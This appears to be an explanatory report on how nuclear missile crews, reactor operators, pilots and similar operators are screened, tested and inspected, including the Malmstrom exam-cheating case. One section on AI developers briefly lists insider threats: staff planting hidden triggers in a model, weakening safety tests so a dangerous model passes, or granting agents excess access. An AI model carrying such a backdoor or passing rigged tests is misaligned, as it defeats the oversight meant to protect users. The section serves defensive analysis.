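# Inspecting the reliability of people who operate dangerous systems, from nuclear forces to AI developers

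## What it means to assure that operators are reliable

Personnel reliability is the competence, fitness for duty and trustworthiness that a sensitive post requires. An operator is anyone whose authorised, everyday work could cause serious harm through a dangerous system. Operators control nuclear missiles, run reactors, fly airliners, handle lethal pathogens and, lately, work on the most capable AI models. Organisations screen operators before they start, test them while they serve and inspect their units. A commander, executive or regulator then gives outsiders an official assurance that the people and the system are in order, and most outsiders have little else to judge by.

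The missile launch officer is about the plainest example. In Wyoming, crews of two work in underground capsules, and each capsule controls 10 launch facilities for the Minuteman III, an intercontinental nuclear missile. Reporters whom the Air Force took into one capsule in August 2025 described the job in Stars and Stripes (2025). Shifts normally last 24 hours and can stretch to 72 in winter. The capsule has no daylight, the equipment hums constantly, and two small screens show the state of each launch facility.

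In *For missileers, perfection is the goal*, Salanitri quotes Colonel Zannis Pappas, who managed the Air Force's nuclear and missile career field, on the question a commander asks about a missile officer: "Do I trust this guy to be in charge of 10 nuclear warheads?" A commander can watch the officer at work, but to trust the same officer, an outsider has to believe that he knows what to do with a launch order, is still alert in the twentieth hour of a shift and would never misuse the codes. The outsider also has to believe that somebody checked all this recently and would have acted on a bad result.

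Engineering reduces how much depends on any one person. Lieutenant Harrison Martin, the crew commander on shift, told the reporters that he and his partner could not launch on their own even if they tried, because "there are other capsules that would stop us". This safeguard protects against a rogue launch, but it does much less about a crew that mishandles codes or misses an alarm at a missile site. It also depends on the crews in the other capsules, who went through the same training and screening.

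### Competence, fitness and trustworthiness

Competence means that the operator knows the job and can do it. Fitness for duty means being physically and mentally able to do it now. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) draft *Establishment and Implementation of a Trustworthiness Programme in Nuclear Security* (2023) defines trustworthiness as consistently honest behaviour, particularly when people do not know that anyone is observing them. The agency published the final guide in 2026.

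Official programmes define reliability in slightly different ways. *Human Reliability Implementation Guide* (Coates and Eisele, 2014), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, defines it narrowly, as the ability to follow safety and security rules, and lists trustworthiness and "physical and mental suitability" separately. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), the manual for American nuclear forces, combines these qualities. It requires people with nuclear duties to be "dependable, mentally alert, and technically proficient", and to have integrity, emotional stability and a positive attitude to nuclear weapons duty.

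The components of reliability are worth assessing separately, because a pass on one is weak evidence about the others. When Salanitri wrote, launch officers had their competence checked every month: they took three 30-question tests and spent four hours in a simulator. The pass mark was 90 percent, so an officer could miss three questions on a test and stay on duty. Over a four-year assignment, officers answered at least 5,000 questions, including those set by inspectors. All of this testing concerned knowledge and skill, so an officer with perfect scores could still be deep in debt or have slept three hours before the next alert.

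A skilled and honest person can still be unfit for duty. A Department of Defense feature on missile crews describes them leaving the capsule after 24 hours underground, with a two-hour drive still ahead. No written test, background check or drug test would reveal how tired they are by then. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American reactors, treats fatigue as a separate problem for this reason. Its *§ 26.23 Performance objectives* (2008) has one objective for drugs and other impairment and another for fatigue and degraded alertness.

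Suppose that an officer is well rested and knows every procedure, but copies codes for money. This officer is an insider, a person with authorised access who causes harm with it, on purpose or not. (Coates and Eisele use the word more broadly, for anybody with authorised access.) The training that improves an officer's test score also increases the damage that the officer could do if disloyal. The Department of Defense reserves its stricter class of nuclear post, the "critical" position, largely for people who have both access and enough technical knowledge to tamper with a weapon or its controls without detection. Missile crews are in that class.

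Trustworthiness is the hardest of the three to check. The IAEA concedes that nobody can directly observe an insider's intent or motive, so assessors look for odd behaviour instead. The agency also lists as a benefit of these programmes that staff who know they are being observed adjust their conduct to meet expectations. That may well deter people, but it is hard to reconcile with the agency's own definition, because observers then collect evidence mostly from people who know they are being watched.

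Assessors therefore rely on proxies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks reactor operators for reasonable assurance that their staff are trustworthy "as demonstrated by the avoidance of substance abuse". Coates and Eisele go further and treat a fall in confirmed positive drug tests as a sign that staff have become more reliable and thus more trustworthy. But the number of positives also falls when testers take fewer samples or when staff work out the schedule. Someone who passes a drug test can still sell secrets, so passing a check on one component is a poor reason to stop looking at the others. A failed check is a better guide, because someone who fails a drug test may be impaired and has certainly given assessors a reason to look at the other components and ask whether the person breaks other rules.

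### The chain from a test to a public statement

Several people stand between the officer in the capsule and the citizen who hears that the force's operators are reliable, and each relies on a report from the one before.

The chain begins with a test or a screening. This stage produces detailed information, such as which questions the officer got wrong, what a former employer said, and what the credit report contains. Like any sample, though, it is limited. An examiner covers some of the job on one day, and the IAEA points out that a trustworthiness decision rests on what the assessors knew at one point in time. The usual remedy is continuous evaluation, which means monitoring a certified person between formal reviews.

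The next step is certification, a formal decision that a named person may hold a sensitive post. The American nuclear force certifies people under the Personnel Reliability Program, the Pentagon's scheme for vetting and monitoring those with nuclear duties. A certifying official in regular contact with the candidate reads the background investigation and the personnel file, hears from a doctor, conducts an interview and then makes what the Department of Defense calls an "overall common sense judgment". The official's role is valuable because he or she knows the candidate personally and can weigh a ten-year-old lapse against a good record since.

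Some of the information about a candidate also never reaches the official who decides. The doctor alone judges which medical facts bear on the candidate's suitability, and passes on only those. If a victim of sexual assault has chosen a confidential report, the doctor can tell the official to suspend that person from nuclear duties without revealing the assault. This privacy is justified, because people who feared for their posts would avoid the clinic, but it means the official decides knowing less than the doctor does. The Energy Department also condenses information in its own nuclear programme. According to its *What is the HRP?*, a management official combines the supervisor's review, the medical assessment and the drug and alcohol results into a single recommendation. The final result is a yes or a no, so a candidate who barely satisfied everyone receives the same certification as one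 who impressed everyone.

The official may also feel pressure to approve people. The Department of Defense wants vacant nuclear posts filled with certified people "as rapidly as possible", and the commander accountable for judging fitness is likely to be the one short of crew. A more senior reviewing official must examine every decision to decertify somebody but looks at individual records of people who are certified only "as necessary", so a wrongful approval is less certain to be reviewed than a wrongful removal.

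"Certified" can also mislead outsiders, who may not know which of two decisions it refers to. To certify someone under the reliability programme, the official needs evidence only of "potential for technical proficiency". Actual proficiency is assessed separately. Salanitri describes new launch officers training further at their unit and then certifying on their readiness before its leaders.

An inspection assesses a unit rather than a person. In a surety inspection, inspectors examine whether a nuclear unit's people, procedures and equipment keep its weapons safe, secure and under control. The inspectors come from outside the unit and can compare it with others, which no certifying official can do for his or her own people. But a unit's grade doesn't show which officers are strong and which are weak. A pass rate, the share of people or units that meet the standard in a given round, also doesn't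 show how far they are above or below that standard. If the passing score is 90 and every officer scores exactly 90, the pass rate is 100 percent.

Somebody then has to check the inspectors. For the American nuclear force, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon body, oversees surety inspections on behalf of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Its staff can catch a lenient or careless inspection team, but they are further from the launch capsule than the inspectors are, and much of what they learn about any one launch officer is second-hand. Inspectors who have access to weapons must also hold a reliability certification equal to that of the posts they inspect, so the screening can miss the same problems in inspectors that it misses in operators.

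Senior Pentagon officials receive even less detail. Each service sends them an annual count of how many people it certified and decertified, sorted by reason. The form recommended by the Department of Defense has lines for personal conduct, money trouble, crime, drugs, alcohol, security violations and several other causes, but none for poor proficiency. These figures therefore might not change even if crews became much less proficient during the year.

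The chain ends with the public statement. Pappas told Salanitri, an Air Force public affairs writer, that if deterrence fails "we're ready", and Martin told visiting reporters that "the weapon is inherently safe". Both men may be right, but a listener cannot trace such statements back to the scores, the interviews or the doctor's reservations. The Pentagon classifies its instruction on nuclear weapons technical inspections, so an outsider who learns that a unit passed cannot look up what the inspection required. The speakers add authority, but they also have an interest in sounding confident, because a nuclear force wants its adversaries, who also read its press releases, to believe it is ready.

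Meanwhile, an organisation's own reports, messages, surveys and investigations may describe the same operators quite differently. Outsiders tend to see these internal findings late, if at all.

### Certification, testing, inspection and audit

"Testing", "inspection" and "audit" have fairly exact meanings, though people often use them interchangeably. The standard vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish jointly. Testing means determining a characteristic of something by a set procedure. Inspection means examining something and deciding whether it conforms to detailed requirements or, by professional judgement, to general ones. Audit means gathering relevant information and objectively evaluating how far something meets requirements set beforehand.

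In the missile force, an instructor tests an operator by scoring a simulator session. The session is a proficiency test if it belongs to a recurring series that shows whether the operator can still do the job. A visitor inspects a crew by watching it respond to an alarm and judging the response against the rules. A team conducts an audit when it pulls a year of simulator scores and checks whether commanders took the low scorers off duty. A commander certifies an officer by signing the form that lets the officer serve, without measuring anything new.

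Who does the checking also matters. ISO/IEC call an assessment first-party when the organisation under assessment carries it out, even through an outside consultant it controls. A second party has a user's interest in the result, and this category includes regulators acting for the public. A third party is independent of the organisation and has no such interest. For operators, a security audit needs people independent of the audited work to establish whether security claims are true and whether practices meet a standard.

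The same vocabulary distinguishes verification, which confirms a claim about something that has already happened, from validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. Officials tend to blur the two when they give assurances. The claim "our crews passed in March" can be verified, but "our crews are reliable" is partly a claim about next week's shift, and evidence can at most make that part plausible.

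Inspectors and auditors can both check written rules without checking whether people follow them. Salanitri describes a rule that takes any officer who scores below 90 percent off alert duty until retrained. To confirm that people follow this rule, an auditor has to find every score below 90 percent and compare it with the duty rosters for the days after each one. Even then, the auditor will miss a low score that an instructor never wrote down. The IAEA wants national authorities to make sure that licence holders consistently implement the procedures, and suggests inspections as a way to do it.

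Some rules are hard to check this way. American nuclear personnel must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. An inspector can easily establish that everyone has heard of this duty, because the certifying official explains it in the interview. It is much harder to establish whether people carry it out. A unit with no reports may have no problems, or its members may have agreed to keep quiet. To find out which, the inspector has to look for problems in other sources, such as police or medical records, and then check whether anyone had reported them.

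### Operators at an AI developer

At an AI developer, an operator is anyone with privileged access to model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), training runs, test environments or the permissions of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on computers with some independence). Administrators of storage and computing clusters can reach the weights. They could leave a copy poorly protected or give one to a rival company or a foreign government, and nobody can recall a stolen copy. Researchers and engineers who run training choose the data and the behaviour to reward. They could teach a model something harmful by mistake, or deliberately plant a hidden trigger that changes what it does. Staff who build test environments could accidentally leave a path to the internet in a supposedly sealed system, or secretly weaken a test so that a dangerous model passes. Those who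 set agent permissions could give an agent far more access than its task needs, through haste or for their own purposes. Security staff who control accounts and logs are operators too, since they could overlook an intrusion or erase its traces. So are contractors with the same access and managers who can order exceptions to the rules. Even a brilliant, honest engineer in any of these roles could approve the wrong change when tired.

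## Certifying individuals and monitoring them afterwards

The Air Force publishes detailed rules for deciding whether to trust an individual with nuclear weapons, including the form numbers. The Pentagon-wide manual dates from 2015 and was last amended in May 2022. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) reprints it with the service's own additions. A reader can use these two documents to follow an officer who moves to a missile crew from another Air Force job and see who knows what about her at each step.

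### How an officer gets certified

The unit classifies the post before anyone evaluates the officer. Her post on a missile crew is classed as critical, the stricter class, and requires a Top Secret clearance. Posts in the less strict class, called controlled, require only a Secret clearance. They usually give access to weapons without the technical knowledge to misuse them, as in the case of a crane operator who moves weapons.

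The Department of Defense lets the certifying official grant an officer interim certification before her background investigation is finished, provided that she already holds a recent lower-level clearance. The unit marks her access badge and may not pair her with another interim officer. The Air Force allows no interim certification for controlled posts. An officer waiting for Top Secret clearance has already passed the check that a crane operator in a controlled post is still waiting for, so it makes sense that only the more dangerous post gets the exception.

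Most of the screening is reading files, and it begins before she moves. A team at the Air Force Personnel Center, the Administrative Qualification Cell, reads her personnel, medical and security records and sends a recommendation to her future commander. The commander she is leaving would previously have done this. Air Force officials told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that many of those commanders had no nuclear experience, so they often applied the standards too strictly or too loosely, and often finished late (*Defense Nuclear Enterprise*, 2017).

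Medical staff at the new base check anything added to her records since the cell finished. She also takes a drug test, but she can take it any time from 30 duty days before certification to 30 duty days after, so she may start work before anyone sees the result. People in certain command-and-control posts can also face random polygraph examinations.

The certifying official then interviews her personally, and may not combine the interview with a welcome briefing. The official reviews a list of concerns, from debt to misuse of computers, along with circumstances that make each one less serious. For example, debts after a divorce count for less than debts from gambling. Unexplained wealth is as much a warning sign as unpaid bills.

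The official must decertify a person on a few findings, including drug dealing, a severe substance use disorder, a revoked clearance and any past use of a drug that can cause flashbacks. The same mandatory list includes the official's own loss of confidence in the person, so the official keeps some discretion. An outsider who reads "mandatory decertification" therefore can't tell whether the cause was a laboratory result or the official's doubts.

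### Monitoring, suspension and return

After a candidate joins the crew, the certifying official must observe her frequently, but also learns much about her from other people. Supervisors pass on anything that bears on her reliability. Air Force investigators report findings from their cases. Continuous vetting keeps her clearance under review between the security questionnaires she fills in every five years. Military doctors must tell the official about a relevant problem before she next goes on duty, or immediately if they prescribe a sedating or psychoactive drug that could affect her decisions.

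Treatment off the base is harder to monitor. The Department of the Air Force requires certified personnel to report any treatment that may affect their reliability, on or off the base, including by phone or video. If someone pays a private therapist and doesn't report it, their unit may have no other way of finding out.

If someone in a reliability programme keeps quiet about a colleague whose behaviour worries her, her silence can count against her own reliability. Pentagon officials have tried for decades to get people to report on one another. When GAO published *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* in 1992, they were already rewriting the programme's directive, partly to put more emphasis on reports from peers. The colleague best placed to observe a missile crew member is the one who shares the capsule with her for a 24-hour shift and has to go on working with her afterwards.

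If she is away for more than 60 days with nobody able to evaluate her, staff screen her records for that period and the official interviews her again before she returns to nuclear duty.

If a concern arises, the official can suspend her for up to three months and extend the suspension in three-month steps, up to a total of one year. Suspected suicidal behaviour leads to suspension until she has had a mental health assessment, and an alcohol-related incident leads to at least a suspension. The official can return her to duty at any point if the problem has gone or no longer matters. If it still affects her reliability, the official must finish decertifying her before the year is up.

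To decertify someone, the certifying official must give them the reasons in writing within 15 working days, and the reviewing official approves or rejects the decision within another 15. An approved decertification goes on the person's permanent record. If the reviewing official rejects it, Air Force staff destroy the case file and the form. This protects people whom a commander wrongly suspected, but auditors then can't use these files to count how often reviewing officials overrule certifying officials, or to find out whether the certifying official turned out to be right.

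A person who has been removed can return if the reason for the removal no longer exists. Air Force headquarters decides, after the certifying and reviewing officials make recommendations. If it approves, the person goes through the full initial screening again. Someone who has had an alcohol use disorder must first complete intensive treatment and a year of strict aftercare, and get a favourable psychological evaluation.

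The Air Force insists that removal is neither a punishment nor grounds for one, but a person can still lose a great deal by it. Under a parallel scheme for its security forces, those who don't qualify must retrain for another job or leave the service.

### How many people hold a certification

According to Pentagon data that GAO published, 10,603 military personnel were certified under the Personnel Reliability Program on 31 December 2016. The Air Force had 5,919 of them, the Navy 3,880, the Marine Corps 693 and the Army 111. Another 36,464 people qualified under the Air Force's separate standards for armed security forces, but that figure includes security forces at ordinary bases, so adding it to the first would overstate the size of the nuclear workforce.

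GAO's table counts only people who were certified on that day. Calculating a decertification rate would require the number removed during the year, which the services send to the Pentagon but the table does not include.

These decisions are sometimes reversed. In early 2016, a one-off Air Force review re-examined 3,167 members of its security forces whom officials had earlier decertified or disqualified from the programme. It found 539 still ineligible and 2,628, or 83 percent, eligible. Some of those found eligible had recovered from a medical problem. Others had been removed under rules that the Pentagon later dropped, including one about poor performance after hypnosis. But the Air Force also had a reason to be lenient, because it was short of qualified guards and anyone who failed the review would have to leave the career field. The figures don't show how many of the 83 percent had changed,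 how many should never have been removed, or how many benefited from the shortage.

### Two civilian schemes

The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program, set out in Part 712 of the federal energy regulations, covers people who work on nuclear explosives or could reach large quantities of weapons-usable material. The fitness-for-duty rule of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Part 26 of the same regulations, covers people with access to commercial reactors. Both follow much the same steps as the military programme.

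| Step | Personnel Reliability Program, as the Air Force runs it | Human Reliability Program | Fitness-for-duty rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A commander in regular contact with the person | A certifying official, after a government security review | The company that runs the plant |
| Medical check | Staff review records, with a mental health consultation where needed | A medical assessment and psychological interview every year, with written psychological tests every third year | A professional assesses fitness when a concern arises |
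| Drug tests | Once every calendar year for military personnel | Random, at least once every 12 months | Random, at a yearly rate of 50 percent of the workforce |
| Alcohol | An incident leads to suspension | Random tests, at least once every 12 months | Tests alongside those for drugs |
| Removal | Suspension for up to a year, then return or decertification | Immediate removal while officials review the case | At least 14 days for a first positive drug test, a permanent ban for subverting a test |
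| Return | Headquarters approval and full rescreening after decertification | A management decision, with a right to a hearing | A fitness assessment and follow-up tests |

The largest difference from the military program is the Energy Department's yearly psychological interview. A military doctor who reads a file learns about problems that somebody has already treated and recorded, while a psychologist who meets the person every year might notice a problem the person never took to a doctor. The interview still relies heavily on honest answers.

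The two departments also have different rules on hallucinogens. The Energy Department looks for use in the past five years, or for flashbacks from earlier use. The Pentagon excludes anyone who has ever taken a drug that could cause flashbacks. Staff in both programmes handle the same weapons, so it is hard to see how evidence about risk could support both rules.

Under the NRC's rule, a worker who gives a sample goes straight back into the pool. At a 50 percent annual testing rate, a worker therefore has about a 61 percent chance of going a year without a random test (e<sup>−0.5</sup>, if the draws are spread over the year) and a 37 percent chance of going two years. The military's yearly test reaches everybody, but if the testers do only the required minimum, someone who gives a sample in February knows that the next test is at least ten months away.

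The NRC has proposed to lower its random testing rate for some workers. The law firm Pillsbury explains that the rate would fall to 25 percent for plant employees outside critical safety and security jobs, and stay at 50 percent for contractors, vendors and those in critical jobs. At 25 percent, a worker's chance of going a year without a random test rises to about 78 percent. The NRC argues that the first group has lower rates of positive tests and of subversion, which means attempts to cheat the test, for example with substituted urine. This argument has some merit, but the low rates may partly result from the testing that the NRC wants to reduce. They also leave out anyone who cheated successfully, since those tests are recorded as clean. The proposal would also let plants test saliva, which makes cheating harder because a collector can watch the person give the sample.

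The permanent ban for subverting a test is much harsher than the 14-day minimum for a first positive result. This makes sense if the test is also meant to judge trustworthiness, because a worker who smuggles in someone else's urine has planned to deceive the people responsible for safety. A worker who smoked cannabis at the weekend may just be unfit for duty.

Plants must count subversion attempts by type. The rule as printed in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, also requires them to analyse their testing data at least once a year and correct the weaknesses they find. Under NRC guidance, inspectors should sample test records, including those of subversion attempts, and look at how a plant decided that someone could return to work. Outsiders can also use the annual statistics. NRC's *Summary of Fitness for Duty Program Performance Reports for Calendar Year 2014* added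 several years of positive test rates for individual sites, which could expose a bad plant that a national average would hide.

The NRC has been slow to publish the data it collects, however. In May 2025 the newest annual summary of positive-test and subversion figures listed on its *Performance Reports* page covered 2015. The NRC had later data, because it gave figures for 2016 to 2019 to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), which used them to design measures of testing, violations and subversion for inspectors to use.

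### The 2014 verdict on the military programme

An independent team reported to the Department of Defense (2014) after visiting its nuclear forces and listening to people of every rank. The team did not object to the purpose of the Personnel Reliability Program, but it called the programme in practice "enormously wasteful, harmful" and concluded that it failed to help commanders determine who was fit for duty.

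The reviewers argued that commanders had once used the programme to monitor all the pressures in a person's life, including money, family and career, but that fear of inspectors had turned it into a check of medical records. Inspectors went through years of files on hundreds of people, and sooner or later found someone who had returned to work without the right entry. Units protected themselves by adding steps that no Pentagon rule required. Nobody in the chain of command objected when one doctor, who served four sites, ordered a complete review of every newcomer's records, even for people already in the programme. This review could keep newcomers from useful work for six to eight weeks.

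Many units suspended people for any medical or dental appointment off the base and made them go back to the military clinic for reinstatement. A broken finger or an eye examination could also lead to suspension. During the clearance review held every five years, units took people off duty whether or not anyone had a reason to doubt them.

Some of the most conscientious people responded by skipping examinations and treatment they needed, because they didn't want to leave their colleagues short-handed. The programme was meant to alert commanders to health problems, but it gave some people a reason to avoid diagnosis.

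Others used the programme to get out of work. Anyone who wanted to avoid an alert or a guard shift could say they were stressed, and a nervous commander would suspend them. People in the force called this "playing the card". Trainees could do the same to avoid a nuclear assignment altogether.

The reviewers also thought that the programme focused on the wrong risk. Many of the extra procedures dealt with medicines. But when a Defense Science Board task force asked commanders and programme staff in 2010 to compare the risks around nuclear systems from reactions to medicine and from stress over work, family and money, they were far more worried about stress. The reviewers heard the same answer four years later.

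The reviewers based these findings on visits and conversations. They said they were interested in perceptions as well as facts, and they didn't count how many people had skipped treatment or played the card. The extra procedures are easier to establish than the behaviour they caused, because the reviewers could compare local practice with the Pentagon's requirements.

They proposed giving responsibility back to commanders. After a medical appointment, people would tell their supervisor or commander, who would deal with any problem. Failure to speak up would be a matter for military discipline. Inspectors would stop auditing individual records and instead check that a unit had a working way to inform its commander. Units would suspend people only for an actual cause and drop every requirement that went beyond the Pentagon's own. The programme would cover only people with direct access to nuclear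 systems or a role in commanding them.

The Pentagon accepted much of this. According to GAO, it reduced the standards to nine essential elements and told inspectors to rely more on interviews and discussions of hypothetical cases. Air Force inspectors now open the records only if those conversations show that people don't know the procedures. Officials at one missile or bomber wing told GAO that people had become more comfortable admitting mistakes. That is encouraging, though the officials were describing their own unit's inspection.

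Interviews alone can show that clinic staff know when to notify a commander but miss that they failed to do it last month. The Navy's inspectors still review a sample of health records from people recently certified or reinstated, which is a useful extra check. This seems the better compromise, as long as a missing entry doesn't lower the whole unit's grade.

The larger difficulty is that the remedy depends even more on people telling their commander the truth. The reviewers had good reason to think that most would, but certifiers worry most about the few who would not. Three cases from outside the missile force show how such people can get past the checks.

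### When the certifier depends on disclosure

Bruce Ivins researched anthrax vaccines at the Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland from 1980. The Justice Department concluded that he alone sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. A National Academy of Sciences committee later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. Even if he was innocent, his history matters here because the Army gave him access to anthrax without knowing that history.

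An expert behavioural panel, led by the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff, read Ivins's psychiatric records with a court's permission and published its report in 2011. Ivins had a long history of mental disturbance, had burgled sorority houses and had harassed a woman he knew from university. The panel concluded that this history would have disqualified him from a Secret clearance if officials had known about it when he started work.

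The panel reported that the Army could have found the information in his medical records, which were accessible to anyone who pursued it, and that he had signed releases allowing investigators to look. Nobody followed up. The applicant's silence was only part of the problem, because the certifiers relied on his account even though they had permission to check it.

The Germanwings co-pilot who crashed an Airbus into the French Alps in March 2015, killing all 150 people on board, had suffered a depressive episode while training in 2008 and 2009, and his certifiers knew about it. German aviation doctors first refused to renew his medical certificate, then issued one with a note that required special attention to any relapse. He passed an examination every year after that, the last in the summer of 2014. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that his symptoms returned that December.

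Between then and the crash, the co-pilot saw several private doctors, including a psychiatrist who prescribed antidepressants. Two weeks before the flight, one doctor diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment. Neither the doctors nor the co-pilot told the aviation authorities. He kept flying and withheld some of his sick notes from the airline. The BEA's final report in 2016 concluded that neither the authorities nor his employer could have stopped him from flying that day, because nobody had told them.

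The investigators gave two main reasons why the co-pilot and his doctors stayed silent. German doctors risked prosecution if they broke confidentiality, and although the law allowed them to do so in the face of imminent danger, it didn't clearly define such danger. The co-pilot probably feared losing his career. He also had no insurance against the loss of income, and had complained in an email that the note on his medical certificate was making it hard to buy any. The note was there so that certifiers would watch for a relapse, but by making insurance harder to get, it also increased the financial loss he risked by admitting one.

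The third case involves many people and no known disaster. To get a medical certificate, American pilots fill in a form that asks about illnesses and disability benefits. In August 2023 the *Washington Post* reported that federal officials were investigating nearly 5,000 pilots, all military veterans. The officials suspected them of collecting disability benefits from the Department of Veterans Affairs for conditions they had hidden from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). By then the FAA had closed about half the cases and ordered about 60 pilots to stop flying while it reviewed their fitness.

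The 60 are a small fraction of the total, and many of the others were probably safe to fly. Veterans can draw benefits for minor complaints, and leaving one off a form doesn't make a pilot dangerous. Still, each of these pilots was suspected of telling two government agencies different things about their health, and the regulator didn't notice.

The FAA could have found these pilots much earlier by comparing two federal databases, as investigators eventually did. A similar comparison in the early 2000s checked about 45,000 pilots in northern California against Social Security records and led to dozens of prosecutions. Applicants already consent on the FAA's medical form to a search of a national register of problem drivers. But the FAA didn't routinely check pilots against benefit records, so for years it relied almost entirely on their word.

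These cases call for different fixes. Officials who already had Ivins's permission needed only to request his records. Regularly comparing databases would have caught most of the pilots. Neither fix would have worked for the Germanwings co-pilot, because the decisive information was a few weeks old and held by private doctors. A clearer duty to report might have led one of them to call the authorities, but it might also have kept him away from doctors, as the fear of suspension did with some American nuclear personnel. Wider searches would mostly flag harmless people, because murderous insiders are so rare.

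Another approach is to protect the income of people who admit to a problem and give them a dependable way back to work, so that they lose less by being honest. The military programme offers some of this, because a suspended officer keeps her job and can return as soon as the problem is over. But the 2014 reviewers found that some people claimed to be stressed in order to get suspended, while others avoided doctors for fear of being suspended. People's willingness to report a problem seems to have depended partly on whether they wanted to stay on duty, so commanders probably heard least from those who most wanted to keep their posts.

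## Testing what operators know and can do

A proficiency test should depend less on an operator's honesty than an interview or a medical form does, but only if the operator hasn't seen the answers. Launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana shared answers to their monthly exams for about two years, and their commanders could not tell from the pass rate.

### Written, simulator and field tests

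A written test shows what an operator knows. It is cheap, everyone can answer the same questions, and an examiner can cover many topics in an hour. But someone who can recite a procedure may still carry it out too slowly or in the wrong order when three alarms sound at once. Operators can also cheat on a written test by texting each other the answers.

In a simulator, examiners can stage emergencies that an operator may never meet in a career, and watch how a crew diagnoses the fault and divides the work. But they can only stage emergencies that somebody has thought of, and a crew in a simulator expects trouble, unlike a crew in the nineteenth hour of a quiet shift.

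In a field test, an examiner watches operators at their real post with their real equipment, including whatever is broken that day. But the situations that matter most rarely arise there. A missile crew, for example, can't launch a missile for practice, and a reporter raised this problem at a Pentagon briefing in March 2014. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who led the command in charge of the missile force, answered that crews make decisions every day that an evaluator can judge, and that the simulator covers the emergencies. That briefing, the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), is also the fullest official account of the Malmstrom case.

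American reactor operators take a mixture of these tests. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 55.59, requires every licensed operator to complete a requalification programme lasting at most two years and then promptly start another. Operators must pass a comprehensive written exam in each programme and an operating test every year, which takes place partly in a simulator and partly on a walk through the plant. Supervisors or instructors also observe and evaluate them between tests, and operators who do badly get extra training.

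This mixture is useful because one result can contradict another. An operator who got the written answers from a friend still has to handle a simulated coolant leak in front of an examiner, and a large gap between the two results would be a reason to look more closely. The main weakness is that the company running the plant normally writes and gives the tests, under a programme that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has approved, although the commission keeps the right to examine operators directly.

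Missile crews had a mixture too, but Wilson said that by 2014 their simulator sessions had become evaluations, like the written tests. Crews had few chances to learn from a mistake without having it held against them.

### The shared exams at Malmstrom

Malmstrom's 341st Missile Wing was responsible for 150 Minuteman III missiles. Burns (2014) reported in *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring* that the exams at the centre of the cheating case covered emergency war orders, the messages about targeting and launching missiles. The pass mark was 90 percent, but officers felt they had to score 100 every time. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James told reporters that in some cases the scores alone had decided who got promoted.

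Wilson insisted that none of the officers had needed the answers to pass. Lowther (2015), who had served on the investigation team, agreed in *A year later*. He wrote that officers shared answers to be sure of a perfect score, which helped their careers and kept them out of trouble.

The Air Force discovered test cheating in its nuclear force by accident, when criminal investigators looking into synthetic drugs found test material on officers' phones. According to the Associated Press article *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*, the drug inquiry began with two officers at a base in California, whose messages led investigators to 11 others at six more bases, including Malmstrom.

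Investigators nicknamed the four officers at the center of the cheating "the librarians". They sent out test answers by text message, including a photograph of a classified one. Three of the four were also under investigation for drugs. Officials first thought that the cheating had taken place in August and September 2013, but investigators found signs of it on the phones from November 2011 to November 2013. The Personnel Reliability Program required everyone who knew about the cheating to report it, but nobody did during those two years.

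### How many officers took part

The published numbers range from 34 to 100. They grew as investigators found more people, but officials also counted different groups at different times.

| Date in 2014 | Number | Whom it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | 34 | One officer who sent answers, 16 who received them and 17 who admitted at least knowing |
| Late January | 92 | Everyone then under investigation for cheating or for knowing about it |
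| February | 79 | Officers against whom the commander's investigation found evidence, out of 88 it examined. It cleared the other nine |
| 27 March | 100 | Everyone investigated up to then, including the nine cleared |
| 27 March | 82 | Officers who faced discipline from their commanders |

The 82 exceeds the 79 because commanders took on three more cases after the investigation report was finished. Criminal investigators still held another nine cases, eight of them for mishandling classified information. The number 91 also appears in accounts of the case. It can mean either the cases commanders handled (the 82 plus those of nine officers they cleared) or the officers nobody had cleared (the 82 plus the criminal investigators' nine).

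According to Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired*, 28 of the 79 had both sent and received answers, four had only sent them, and 30 had received them. Nine had asked for answers and got them, and three had asked but got none. The other five had known about the sharing but said nothing.

Malmstrom had roughly 190 launch officers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014), so the 79 were about 42 percent of them. At the March briefing, Wilson preferred to talk about the 99.5 percent of his command's 25,000 people who did their jobs with excellence. Most of those 25,000 never took a launch officer's exam, so the 99.5 percent figure is very weak evidence about launch officers.

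### A few culprits or a whole culture

Wilson also argued that the cheating would probably never have happened without the four officers at its centre. This is hard to reconcile with the breakdown, in which 32 officers sent answers to somebody. Some may only have forwarded answers from the four, but they were still willing to pass them on.

The investigation report, which the Associated Press quoted at length, suggests that the cheating was older and more widespread. Instructors at the California base where launch officers train had led students to expect help on tests once they reached their missile base. Three-quarters of the accused were lieutenants, who had probably learned to cheat from the people already there.

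The investigators also surveyed missile officers, and 60.2 percent agreed at least to some degree that their squadron's leaders knew of improper behaviour. Another 10.4 percent declined to answer. The investigators concluded, however, that no commander had known about the specific forms of cheating they uncovered. These findings could both be right, because the survey measured what officers believed about their superiors, and "improper behaviour" covers more than texting answers. According to the investigators, commanders demanded high scores and tolerated small favours for officers who might fall short, which made it hard for a young officer to know when help became cheating.

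Nine leaders lost their posts in March 2014. They included the colonel in charge of missile operations and his deputy, the commanders of all three missile squadrons, and the commander of the support squadron that ran the monthly exams. The wing commander, Colonel Robert Stanley, resigned. The Air Force punished no generals. By February 2015, according to Lowther, 16 of the officers who had cheated or kept quiet had lost pay and been reprimanded, and most of the others had received milder written discipline.

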